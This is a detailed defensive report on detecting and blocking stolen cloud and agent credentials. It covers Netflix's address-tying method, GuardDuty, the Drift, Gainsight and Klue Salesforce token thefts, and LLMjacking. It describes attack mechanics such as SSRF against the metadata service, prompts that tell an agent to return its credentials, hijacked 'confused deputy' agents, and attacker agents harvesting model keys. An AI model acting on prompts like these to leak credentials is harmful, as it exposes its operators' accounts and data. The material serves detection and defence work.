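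More detailed baselines do not guarantee better detection. Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their method on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team, a group that tests defences by attacking them, had broken into accounts. They scored 13,102 days of individual users' activity, 60 of which included the red team's work. Their detector gave a randomly chosen attack day a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day about 73% of the time, while two simple baselines did so about 76% of the time. The researchers removed computer accounts from the data before the test, so the result does not show how well the method works on agents.

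## Amazon cloud credentials used away from their machine

Security teams checked where software's API calls came from well before companies deployed AI agents. The best-documented examples protect servers on Amazon's cloud, which use the same kind of short-lived credentials as many agents.

### How a server gets its credentials

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, called instances. An administrator can assign a role to an instance, so that programs running there can use the role's permissions without a stored password. *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, a 2018 paper by William Bengtson, then a security engineer at Netflix, explains that EC2 assumes the role when the instance starts and passes temporary credentials to the metadata service. This service is a web address that only the instance can reach. Programs on the instance read the credentials from it, and Amazon replaces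 the credentials every one to six hours.

The credentials include a secret key that a program uses to sign each request. Amazon checks the signature and the expiry time, but unless the customer adds a rule, it accepts a valid signature from any machine. Copied credentials therefore work on a laptop on another continent until they expire.

An attacker can often copy the credentials without breaking into the server. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gives a web application a link to the metadata service, and the application fetches it and returns the credentials in its reply. With an agent, a prompt asking for the credentials may be enough. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, flags prompts that tell an agent to read the metadata service or return its credentials.

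### Tying each credential to one address

Netflix first listed every IP address its servers had used in the past hour and compared each log entry with the list. But Netflix had hundreds of thousands of servers, according to Duo's *Trailblazer Hunts Credential Abuse in AWS*, and Amazon limits how quickly customers can query their own inventory. At that size, detection took half an hour or more.

Bengtson's replacement needs no inventory. When EC2 assumes a role for an instance, CloudTrail records the event with the instance's identifier as the session name. The same name then appears in the record of every call made with those credentials. The software reads the records in order and keeps a table:

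1. When EC2 assumes a role for an instance, add a row with the instance's identifier, the role, an empty address field and an expiry time at least six hours away. If the row already exists, extend its expiry time.
2. When a call with temporary credentials appears, find its row. If there is no row, ignore the call.
3. If the row's address field is empty, enter the address the call came from.
4. If the field already contains an address, compare the two. A different address means that somebody has probably copied the credentials.

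Suppose an instance starts at 9:00 and makes its first call a minute later. The software records that call's address in the table. If a call with the same credentials comes from another address at 11:00, the software raises an alert, regardless of the distance between the two. Credentials issued before monitoring began have no row, but Amazon replaces them all within six hours, so the warm-up period is about six hours, much shorter than Sentinel's. The main delay comes from CloudTrail records, which can arrive 15 to 20 minutes late.

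Several harmless events can change the address. When an Amazon service makes a follow-up call with the instance's credentials, the log contains the service's name instead of an address. Calls through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between the customer's network and an Amazon service, show the instance's private address, so each row may need one public and one private address. An engineer may also attach a new address to a running instance. Bengtson handles this by looking for a record of that change before raising an alert.

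If a thief makes the first call, the table records the thief's address. The real server's first call then triggers an alert, so the theft is still detected, but the alert flags the server's address instead of the thief's. A script that makes a logged call as soon as the instance starts reduces this risk.

The method misses an attacker who never takes the credentials off the server. With SSRF, the attacker can have the application send the API request from the correct address. Bengtson suggests also checking the user-agent string, because such a request comes from the application's general web library instead of Amazon's software development kit. The string is more reliable here than in most checks, since an SSRF attacker usually can't control the request's headers. An attacker who can run commands on the server can avoid this check too.

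The published evidence is thin. *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, a conference talk by Bengtson and McPeak, described one real detection, in which a developer had copied a server's credentials to a laptop and used them through the company VPN. Bengtson's paper calls the method highly effective but does not report its recall or false-positive rate.

### Amazon's two findings

GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, has a similar check for all its customers. One alert, or "finding", covers instance credentials used from outside Amazon's network. A thief could avoid this alert by renting an Amazon server and making the calls from there. Bengtson and McPeak noted in 2018 that Netflix's own method would catch this. Amazon closed the gap in January 2022 by adding a second finding for credentials used from an address belonging to a different Amazon account (AWS, 2022).

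AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists both findings as high severity by default. The second drops to medium if the other account belongs to the same organisation. Companies that send all their outbound traffic through a central account or an office gateway can trigger false alerts, and Amazon advises them to suppress the findings for that account or address range.

GuardDuty also stops raising the finding for a remote host or account if calls from it continue, because its model eventually classifies them as expected. This reduces repeated false alarms, but a team that overlooks the first alerts about a thief may get no more. Keeping unresolved alerts out of the baseline, as Ghantasala and colleagues propose, would avoid this problem.

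The findings now cover more than ordinary servers. For Lambda, which runs a customer's code on demand without the customer managing a server, there is a finding for use outside Amazon but none for use from another Amazon account. A thief with a Lambda function's credentials can therefore still avoid a finding of this kind by using them from a rented Amazon server. In July 2026, Amazon extended both findings to ECS, its service for running containers. Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, tested the finding for use outside Amazon by copying a container's credentials to an outside computer and trying to list the account's users and storage folders. Both calls failed for lack of permission, but GuardDuty still raised the finding.

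### What Amazon offers for agents

SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026) reported that Amazon introduced a GuardDuty addition for AI systems on 14 July 2026. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, the addition analyses logs from three Amazon services: Bedrock, for calling language models; AgentCore, for running agents; and SageMaker, for machine learning.

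One of GuardDuty AI Protection's three findings flags unusual calls to a model. GuardDuty learns which models and API functions each identity uses, which addresses and networks it calls from, and what user-agent strings it sends. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists a default severity of low for this finding and for the other two, which cover abnormal token volumes and direct prompt injection. It makes sense that the instance findings are rated high by comparison, because a server's credentials should almost never appear outside Amazon, whereas a previously unseen address is weak evidence when an agent's containers start and stop often.

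The documentation for the stolen-credential findings names EC2, ECS and Lambda, but not AgentCore. Another detection rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (2026), covers AgentCore. Researchers had shown that code running in AgentCore's sandbox could read the agent's temporary credentials from the metadata service and send them out. The rule fires when an AgentCore role successfully calls an Amazon service that it has not called in the past seven days. It excludes nine services that agents normally need, such as Bedrock and logging. Despite its name, the rule does not check where a call came from, so an analyst then compares the source address with AgentCore's.

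The rule would miss a thief who used the credentials only to run models on Bedrock, and it would not have flagged Usuda's failed calls. It would also raise a false alert every month for an agent that reads from a database service only at the end of the month, unless the team excluded that combination of agent and service.

### Where an origin check works for agents

An origin check compares where a call came from with where the company runs its software. It needs only one call, while a speed limit needs two, so it can flag a thief's first call. It also works when sessions overlap or when the thief's server is in the same city as the agent.

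Netflix's version suits short-lived machines because it ties the address to a credential rather than to the whole account. If the company with the invoice agent from the previous section replaced its permanent key with separate temporary credentials for each container, each set would have its own row in the table. The agent could then move between regions without causing alerts, but a thief using its credentials from a rented server in Frankfurt would cause one.

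The check depends on each credential being used from a stable address that few others share. If agents share a gateway, one that used another's key would pass the check.

By default, a serverless function on Lambda makes its calls from addresses that Amazon owns and can reassign, so the customer has no short list of its own addresses to check against. Allowing all of Amazon's addresses would also allow calls from any thief who rents a server there.

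When another company runs the agent, that company controls the addresses it connects from. Anthropic publishes a range of 2,048 addresses from which its model Claude connects to customers' services. All of Anthropic's services share the range, and no customer can have a dedicated address, so a rule that allows the range admits Anthropic's infrastructure as a whole. Anthropic's general list, *IP addresses*, also includes a second outgoing range of 4,096. An origin check can still flag a thief who calls from somewhere else, but it can't distinguish one Claude customer's agent from another's. One agent may also use two sets of addresses. Qoder, which hosts coding agents, sends their tool calls from one pool and their sandbox traffic from another. The August 2025 theft of tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent that its maker ran for many companies, tested origin checks in practice.

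Agents on employees' laptops move between homes, offices and hotels. Netflix handled this for its developers by issuing credentials that worked only through the company VPN. Malware on a laptop can also make calls from the same address as the agent. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that 44% of the machines compromised in one wave of Shai-Hulud, a credential-stealing campaign, held more than ten secrets.

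### Refusing the call

If a company knows where a credential belongs, it could block calls from anywhere else instead of raising an alert. McDaniel argues for this general kind of prevention because an agent with a valid key can look normal until a sequence of actions shows otherwise, and by then it may already have used the key. His employer, GitGuardian, sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but his argument about timing is sound. CloudTrail records can arrive up to 20 minutes late, so a thief's script could copy a great deal of data before any alert based on them.

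For some of its roles, Netflix used an access policy that denied any request from outside the company's known gateways, private networks or endpoints. In their talk, Bengtson and McPeak described how a researcher paid by Netflix for reporting security flaws stole credentials through a vulnerable plug-in and tried them on his own machine. Amazon refused his calls even though the role had the necessary permissions. Netflix offered him more money if he could get round the restriction, but Bengtson and McPeak did not report that he succeeded. Netflix could apply the policy only to applications on its internal networks, because its public servers had too many changing addresses to list.

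Amazon later made such lists unnecessary for EC2. According to AWS's *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023), each instance credential includes the private network and private address of the instance that received it. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* gives a policy that compares these with the network and address of each request, and denies the request if either differs. The policy also blocks calls that don't go through VPC endpoints, and it does not cover Lambda.

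The three approaches treat a copied EC2 credential differently:

| Where somebody uses it | Netflix's table | GuardDuty's two findings | Amazon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside Amazon | Alert | Alert | Blocked |
| Another Amazon account | Alert | Alert | Blocked |
| Another server in the same account | Alert, unless the servers share an outgoing address | No alert | Blocked |
| The original server | No alert | No alert | Allowed |

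A false alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken block is more serious because it stops the agent from working. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the addresses it used to reach the code-hosting site GitHub. Pingoru's *Connection failures for organizations restricting GitHub access by IP address* (2026) records an 18-hour incident during which Claude's coding agent could fail to connect for organisations that admitted only listed addresses. HubSpot, a software company that restricts its own Amazon keys by network, recommends studying each key's past use before enforcing a rule, so prevention needs some of the same baseline work as detection.

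Short lifetimes carry less risk of blocking legitimate work if renewal is automatic. Netflix's developers received credentials that lasted 15 minutes to an hour, and software on their laptops renewed them. A 15-minute credential may expire before the first record of its theft reaches CloudTrail, but an attacker who can still reach the source of the credentials can take the next set.

### Tokens tied to a key

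A service can also require callers to prove that they hold a particular cryptographic key, wherever they are. This suits agents that change network address often. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a way to do this for OAuth tokens. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs a message to prove that it holds the private key, and the authorisation server links the token to the public key.

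For every API call, the client signs a new message that includes the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and that the key is the one linked to the token. A thief with only the token cannot sign the message, and an intercepted message is valid only briefly and only for the same method and address. In mutual TLS, the main alternative, the client opens the encrypted connection by proving that it holds a certificate's key, and the token works only with that certificate.

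A token that arrives with the wrong key is also much better evidence of theft than a new country or device, so logging these failures gives a service a useful alert. The protection depends on where the client keeps its private key. If the key is in a file beside the token, as it easily could be on a developer's laptop, malware can copy both. Hardware that never releases the key prevents malware from copying it, though malware on the same machine may still be able to request signatures.

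Many services don't require such proof, though the social network Bluesky now requires DPoP for every authorised request, according to WorkOS, a maker of sign-in software. A company whose agent depends on a service that accepts only plain keys can't add DPoP to that service itself. Amazon also issues plain keys for Bedrock, and Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials* (2026) searches agents' prompts for them. Detection is still necessary for credentials like these.

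### An attacker who stays on the machine

Origin rules and key binding don't stop a hijacked agent, because it is the real agent, calling from the right address and signing with the right key. Elastic calls such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. SSRF is an older example of the same problem, but Bengtson could look for it in the user-agent string because the forged request came from the wrong software library. A hijacked agent's user-agent string normally gives no such clue, because the agent makes its calls with the same tools as before.

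Netflix relied on behaviour to detect attackers already inside its systems. Bengtson and McPeak described a researcher who broke into an application and ran a tool that tried many common Amazon calls. Netflix detected him because one of the calls was to a service it never used. The team also watched for an application's first use of calls that attackers tend to make early, such as listing all storage folders. This once produced an alert about an application whose behaviour had been very consistent, but the cause was a developer doing some research.

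McPeak considered such alerts a good signal because most applications do the same things every day once they are running. This assumption is safer for ordinary software than for a general assistant, which might list storage folders for the first time because a user asked what was in them.

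## The theft of the Drift chat agent's tokens in August 2025

Salesloft owns and runs Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on other companies' websites. Many of these companies connect it to Salesforce, an online service for keeping customer and sales records. In August 2025 a thief used Drift's OAuth tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the thief's actions, precise to the second. It shows fairly well which detection rules would have fired, and how long before the data was taken.

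### How the thief got the tokens

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* traces the theft to Salesloft's GitHub account. An intruder had access to the account between March and June 2025, and used it to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the Amazon environment, or why the company kept the tokens there.

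*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief counted the records in each company's main Salesforce tables, exported large numbers of them, and searched the results for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's investigators concluded that these credentials were the main aim. The thief also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google mail accounts on 9 August. Google said more than 700 companies may have been attacked, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*.

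### Cloudflare's timeline

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and kept its customers' support cases in Salesforce. The thief's actions there were:

| Time (UTC) | Action |
|---|---|
| 12 Aug, 22:14:08 | Logs in from an Amazon address |
| 22:14:09 | Lists every type of record in the account |
| 13 Aug, 19:33:02 | Logs in from the same address and repeats the listing |
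| 19:33:07–19:33:11 | Reads the list of fields in a support case, then runs a broad query on the cases |
| 14 Aug, 00:17:40–00:18:00 | Counts accounts, contacts and users |
| 04:34:39 | Requests up to 5,000 rows on the history of support teams |
| 11:09:14–11:09:22 | Checks that this is not a test system, lists 20 recently active users and reads the API limits |
| 16 Aug, 19:26:37 | Logs in from the same address, then counts the cases |
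| 17 Aug, 11:11:23 | Logs in from an address at DigitalOcean, another cloud provider |
| 11:11:55 | Counts the cases again |
| 11:11:56–11:15:18 | Exports the text of the cases in one bulk job |
| 11:15:42 | Deletes the job |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from other logs. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. Cloudflare learned that its own data was affected only when the two companies notified it on 23 August. In the stolen text, it then found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had presumably pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and found no sign that anybody had used them.

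The only earlier trace was from 9 August, when someone at the same Amazon address used TruffleHog, a program that searches for exposed secrets, to check through Cloudflare's API whether a customer's token was valid. The token was not valid. A single failed check is too common to justify an alert, and nothing connected this one with Drift at the time.

### Scores from the human rules

Suppose Cloudflare had applied Trackly's seven rules to Salesforce's logs for the Drift account, with the user-agent string in place of the browser fingerprint.

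The new-device rule would probably have fired at the first login. Cloudflare lists five user-agent strings that the thief used, including those of two Python libraries and "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", a name that suggests a tool for collecting data from many Salesforce accounts. Cloudflare does not say which string went with which login, or what Drift normally sent. If the string was new, the login would have scored 0.3, the same as an employee logging in from a new phone and just enough for an alert in the lowest band.

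The rules for unusual hours, shared addresses and high numbers of actions would almost certainly not have fired. A website's chat agent may work at any hour, so no hour is unusual. There is no sign in Cloudflare's own logs that other accounts used the thief's addresses. The published timeline has at most five entries in any minute, far below the limit of 50 actions, and the thief exported all the case text in a single job.

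The country and travel rules depend on where Drift's servers were, which Cloudflare does not say. Drift and the thief's first server both ran on Amazon's cloud, so they may have been in the same country or even the same data centre. If they were far apart, the two rules could have added 0.6. The VPN rule could have added another 0.1 if the lookup service counted cloud servers as proxies, for a maximum of 1.0.

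The thief's change of provider before the export would probably not have triggered the travel rule by itself. The thief's last two logins were 15 hours and 45 minutes apart, which is long enough to cover about 15,750 km at 1,000 km/h. Only about a tenth of the earth's surface is farther than that from any given place. But the real Drift agent was presumably also logging in. If it connected from one continent a few minutes before the thief connected from another, the rule would have fired then and again at Drift's next login, and the analyst would have had to work out which of the two was the thief.

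The thief spent much of 14 August exploring the account, but the timeline contains no login that day. Rules that run only at login would not have checked any of that activity.

Some other victims had a better chance of detecting the theft with these rules. Google's list of the thief's IP addresses includes 18 exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides users' locations by relaying their traffic through other computers. Tor would trigger the VPN rule, and it might well trigger the country and travel rules too, because its exit nodes are in many countries.

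### Scores from an agent's baseline

Baselines designed for agents would have had more to work with. The table gives the earliest event that could have triggered each one and the time left before the bulk export began:

| Baseline | Earliest event | Time left | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | First login, 12 Aug | 109 hours | Drift's own addresses |
| Client software | First login, 12 Aug | 109 hours | Drift's usual user-agent string |
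| Calls | Listing of record types, 12 Aug | 109 hours | Whether Drift makes this call itself |
| Resources | Fields of support cases, 13 Aug | 88 hours | Whether Drift uses support cases |
| Volume | First case query, 13 Aug, or the export itself | 88 hours or none | How much Drift normally reads |

The evidence is best for checking a connection's origin. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that sells sign-in software. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from listed addresses. They also matched the indicators that Google published. Before the attack, Salesloft had told customers which addresses Drift used, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so any customer could have made such a list. Okta does not publish the addresses the thief used, but the two servers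 used against Cloudflare were probably outside Drift's range. An origin check would therefore very probably have flagged the first login.

A baseline of Drift's usual client software would have detected the misuse unless Drift used the same Python libraries as the attacker. Even then, the library versions might have differed, and Drift's software is unlikely to have used the name "Multi-Org-Fetcher".

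The calls are harder to judge individually. An integration may have to list record types or read field names when a customer sets it up, and a well-designed one checks the API limits to avoid exceeding them. A combination of new calls would have been much stronger evidence. Somebody working in an unfamiliar account lists every record type, counts the users and checks for a test system, but Drift was already connected to this account. Deleting the export job was also suspicious, but it happened 24 seconds after the export finished, so an alert would have come too late to stop the export.

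The resource baseline has a similar problem. If Drift opened a support case whenever a visitor asked for help, reading a case's fields was normal. The query about the history of support teams is a better candidate for an alert, because a chat agent has little use for that table. The query came early on 14 August, still 79 hours before the export.

Volume would have been the least reliable signal. Most of the thief's exploration moved very little data, because a count query returns one number however large the table is. Cloudflare describes the case query on 13 August as one of the larger early responses, but we don't know whether that was large compared with Drift's normal queries. Cloudflare believes that the thief read the API limits to stay below them and avoid detection.

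If a learned baseline had accepted the first visit as normal instead of excluding it as an unresolved alert, the baseline would have treated the thief's address as familiar on 13, 14 and 16 August. The next new address would not have appeared until 17 August, 33 seconds before the export began.

These results come from one theft and do not measure false alarms. Drift's ordinary traffic at Cloudflare is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the same baselines would have flagged the real agent.

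### A detector that did fire

At least one anomaly detector flagged the thief's activity. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, describes alerts at two American customers of Darktrace, her employer. On 17 August, Darktrace's software flagged a login through the Drift application from the same DigitalOcean address that Cloudflare recorded. The address was rare for that account, which was active from another location at the time. The software also flagged an unusual request to delete data.

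The second customer's alerts came on 18 August. The login, the queries, the bulk job and the deletion all happened within a minute. Darktrace's software proposed disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person's approval.

This is useful evidence that a baseline for an integration account can detect such a theft. But it comes from Darktrace, which sells the detector, and Foulger does not say how many of its other customers the thief stole from without triggering an alert. Both alerts were for the DigitalOcean address, which the thief used at Cloudflare only for the final export. Foulger mentions no earlier visits from the Amazon address, so the thief may have skipped the exploration at these companies, or the software may have missed it.

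Microsoft (2026) is less encouraging, finding that in this and later campaigns the thieves' activity often looked the same as legitimate integration traffic and caused no traditional sign-in anomalies. The two accounts are compatible if "traditional" means rules for employees' sign-ins. Microsoft has since added alerts for when a Salesforce-connected application uses a new address, type of record or API endpoint. These alerts correspond closely to the baselines for origin, resources and calls.

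### Four and a half days, then three minutes

The thief began the bulk export at Cloudflare 33 seconds after logging in and finished it in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. A detector that reads its logs hours later could not have stopped it, nor could one with a delay as short as CloudTrail's. Even an immediate alert would have given an analyst less than four minutes, on a Sunday, to read it, decide that it was real and disable the account.

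An alert about the earlier visits would have left much more time to respond. The first login came four and a half days before the bulk export and 21 hours before the query on 13 August that first returned case data. If the logs had arrived six hours late, at about 04:15 UTC on 13 August, and an analyst had looked at the alert at 09:00, there would still have been more than ten hours to disable the Drift account before the thief read any cases.

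A slow detector could have given Cloudflare enough time to stop the theft, if it had flagged the thief's earlier exploration and somebody had acted on the alert the same day. It would have been too slow for Darktrace's second customer, unless the thief had made earlier visits there too. When the whole theft takes a minute, the company can stop it only by refusing the calls or letting software disable the account without waiting for approval.

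If a false alert automatically disables a chat agent's integration, the harm is fairly small. Website visitors may get no reply for an hour, and some sales enquiries may go unrecorded. Wrongly disabling an agent that processes payments would be more serious.

Okta's address list blocked the calls immediately, but Okta found the failed attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the Salesloft theft. Apparently nobody at Okta received an alert in time to warn other companies. Such an alert could have been an early warning, because a valid Drift token arriving from the wrong address has few innocent explanations.

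The list would not have helped if the thief had made the calls from Drift's own servers. The thief had been inside Drift's Amazon environment, so this may have been possible. Tying the tokens to a cryptographic key, which Okta also recommends, would have helped only if Salesloft had stored the keys more safely than the tokens.

### Who could see the calls

Each login involved three companies: Salesloft, whose agent the thief was imitating; Salesforce, which received the calls; and the customer, which owned the data. The thief's servers called Salesforce directly, so Salesloft's logs of Drift's own activity would not have included the calls. Salesloft's best opportunity to detect the thief was earlier, when the thief was in its GitHub account and cloud environment.

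The customers could get records of the calls from Salesforce, but these were not always detailed enough. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to open a support case with Salesforce to obtain the exact queries the thief ran. Microsoft's new alerts require Salesforce's event-monitoring product. According to Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), one type of Salesforce log, which records total API use, includes the caller's address but no user-agent string, so a rule that checks the client software will not work on it. Two other types include both.

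Cloudflare had enough logs to reconstruct the theft, but it began responding only after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Cloudflare does not say whether anyone was monitoring the Drift account before then. It urges security teams to collect logs of traffic between two outside companies, though these can be difficult to capture. *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026) says that companies typically monitor integration accounts far less closely than employees' accounts.

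Salesforce was in the best position to detect the theft because it could compare customers. Cloudflare's logs showed the thief's address as one new address on one account, but Salesforce's logs must have shown the same few addresses on the Drift accounts of many companies within ten days. Those addresses would have been new to nearly 100% of the accounts, and Salesforce could have ruled out a server move by checking them against the address range that Salesloft had declared.

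### Gainsight and Klue

Thieves have since used the same method with tokens from at least two other companies, Gainsight and Klue. Neither case involved a chat agent, but the credentials were of the same kind. Okta reports that the misuse of tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, began in late October 2025 and exposed more than 200 organisations. Klue collects information about its customers' competitors. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in the Klue theft, reports that the intruder entered through an old credential that Klue had made for an abandoned prototype, then added code to Klue's system to collect its customers' tokens.

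| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | 8 August 2025 | Late October 2025 | 11 June 2026 |
| Access cut off | 20 August | About 20 November | 12 June |
| Thief's addresses | Amazon, DigitalOcean, Tor | VPN services, Tor | Providers in the Netherlands, France and Ukraine |
| User-agent strings | Python libraries, "Multi-Org-Fetcher" | Python libraries, "Multi-Org-Fetcher", others | Another Python library, "5238", blank |
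| First to notice | Salesforce or Salesloft | Salesforce | Klue |

The Gainsight thief left some of the same traces as the Drift thief. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (Krempges, 2025), Gainsight's running account of the incident, lists "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" among the user-agent strings. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, noted in an alert that this string had also appeared in the Drift theft. Google and Cloudflare had published it by early September, so any company that searched its Salesforce logs for it every day could have found the Gainsight thief without a baseline, as long as the thief used that string there.

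That simple signature would have missed the Klue thief. Almost all the malicious requests in Huntress's Salesforce logs had a user-agent string of "5238" or none, and 869 came from a Python library that the earlier lists did not include. A baseline of the client software that Klue normally used would probably have flagged all three kinds of request. The requests also came from new addresses, so an origin check would have worked if Klue's own addresses were known.

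The Klue thief, like the Drift thief, began by listing the types of record in each account. McCabe and Feminella then observed almost 24 hours of continuous queries, with a burst of nearly 1,000 in 15 minutes at one company. That burst averages about 66 a minute, enough to trigger Trackly's rule for rapid actions. The Drift theft would not have triggered it, because the thief exported the data with a bulk job. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per ordinary query, so exporting a million records that way takes at least 500 requests, while a bulk job needs only a few. A volume baseline should therefore count records or bytes as well as calls.

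Datadog also found a rise in failed requests in the Klue logs, another useful sign of misuse. The thief's scripts requested tables that were too large, left out filters that some tables require, and tried to read tables the Klue account had no access to. An established integration should rarely make these mistakes because its developers have already fixed them. Cloudflare's timeline shows no failed Salesforce requests by the Drift thief, who read the field list before querying the cases.

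The Gainsight theft is the only one of the three whose published reason for discovery matches a rule discussed here. According to The Stack, Gainsight told customers that Salesforce had noticed API calls through Gainsight's application from addresses not on an approved list. This is an origin check, but if the misuse began in late October, the check took about four weeks to have an effect. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in the logs of Gainsight's main product, and Krempges told customers to rely on Salesforce's logs instead.

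Klue noticed the intrusion in its own systems after about a day, through unusual network connections to outside addresses. This was much faster, but the thief had already spent most of that day copying data. Recorded Future (2026), another victim, repeats Klue's statement that the activity began on 12 June and ended the same morning, but Datadog's logs show it from 12:56 UTC on 11 June, and Microsoft also recorded queries that day.

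Klue sent a general alert to its customers on 13 June without saying which of them had lost data. Three days later, Huntress employees received an extortion email with the subject line "top secret email". Huntress then confirmed the theft by searching its logs from Salesforce and from Gong, a service that records sales calls. It warns other victims that they may have to request some logs from their vendors, which can take hours. On 17 June, five days after Klue had cut off the access itself, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled the Klue application after detecting unusual activity.

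## Stolen keys to language-model services

The thieves in the Drift, Gainsight and Klue cases wanted their victims' data. An agent also holds the key it uses to call its language model, which may give no access to stored data. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, and bill the key's owner for all use of it. Thieves take these keys mainly to use the computing at the owner's expense. They have no tables to explore or records to export, so most of the evidence is in how much they use the model and what they use it for.

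### Models at the victim's expense

The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) reported that attackers stole cloud credentials from a vulnerable web application and used them to target ten hosted model services. According to Sysdig, they planned to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found a tenfold rise in attackers' requests to models in July 2024, and CyberInsider put the cost at over $100,000 a day.

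Buyers have several reasons to avoid official channels. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial model services, notes that providers block some regions and set prices that students and individual researchers may be unable to afford. Other buyers want someone else to be banned and billed for what they do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One seller offered MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool with no model of its own. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget cap and a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. A buyer can use the cap to keep spending on each key too low for its owner to notice.

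Amazon found attackers using stolen keys to steal more keys. CJ Moses, the company's chief information security officer, reported in November 2026 that the attackers ran ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents for security testing. ARTEX does not include a model, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), so whoever runs it needs access to one. From 3 October to 5 November, ARTEX agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy sensors. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) explains that the decoys posed as model services and the agents used them as their own model. An agent sends its model the context it is working from, so Amazon received the agents' instructions, tool histories and findings.

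In one campaign, the agents searched the internet for exposed servers running programs such as LiteLLM and Dify. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from many applications to several model providers and holds a key for each provider. Dify is a tool for building AI applications, and it stores keys in its settings. The agents tested the keys they found, pooled the working ones, and used them to pay for further searches. They placed little value on keys that had been public for more than 30 days. The decoys recorded work against hundreds of targets, but this evidence comes from the attackers' side and does not show what the victims lost.

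### The test before the spending

Before selling or pooling a stolen key, a thief must find out whether it works. A post by O RLY CYBER (2026) summarises Datadog's research on how thieves test Amazon keys for access to Bedrock. They check whose key it is, list the available models in several regions, and send a tiny prompt with the reply limited to four tokens. Some also look up the account's remaining credit.

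A four-token request will never show up in a volume baseline, but an attacker's calls may all be new for that key. An agent that always uses one model in one region has little need to list models in other regions, and even less to check billing credit. A developer setting up an application might list models too, so the combination of calls is better evidence of misuse than any one call.

Attackers can test stolen credentials very quickly. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) left decoy Amazon credentials on fake machines. On 29 August, a computer in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds somebody had tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model. In an October attack on LiteLLM's own software, described below, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials for model access about four and a half hours after releasing the malicious version. CloudTrail's records arrive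 too late to stop the test, but an alert might still come before most of the spending.

Decoy credentials need no behavioural baseline because no legitimate program uses them, so almost any use is evidence of theft. If a company stores a decoy beside an agent's real key and somebody tries it, the company should assume that the real key was stolen too. The decoy gives no warning if the thief obtains the real key from somewhere else.

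Tests of exposed servers are so common that a gateway open to the internet would exhaust any alert budget if it raised an alert for each one. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, ran 14 decoy model servers for four weeks and received 426,832 requests, or about 1,100 per server per day. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were tests such as listing models, and only about 6% of the addresses sent a request to generate anything. Listing models with a valid private key is much rarer and more serious.

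### What the owner and the provider see

The key's owner and the model provider have different records. Typically, they can see:

| | Owner | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and tokens | Totals by key or project, plus its own agent's logs | Every request |
| Models and regions | Breakdown in usage reports or cloud logs | Every request |
| Errors | Its own agent's errors; on Amazon, other callers' too | Every failed call |
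| Spending | Bills, usage reports and alerts | Usage by all customers |
| Source address | In CloudTrail on Amazon; often missing from usage reports elsewhere | Every request |
| Prompts | Its own agent's; others' only if the service logs them for the owner | Depends on privacy terms and retention |

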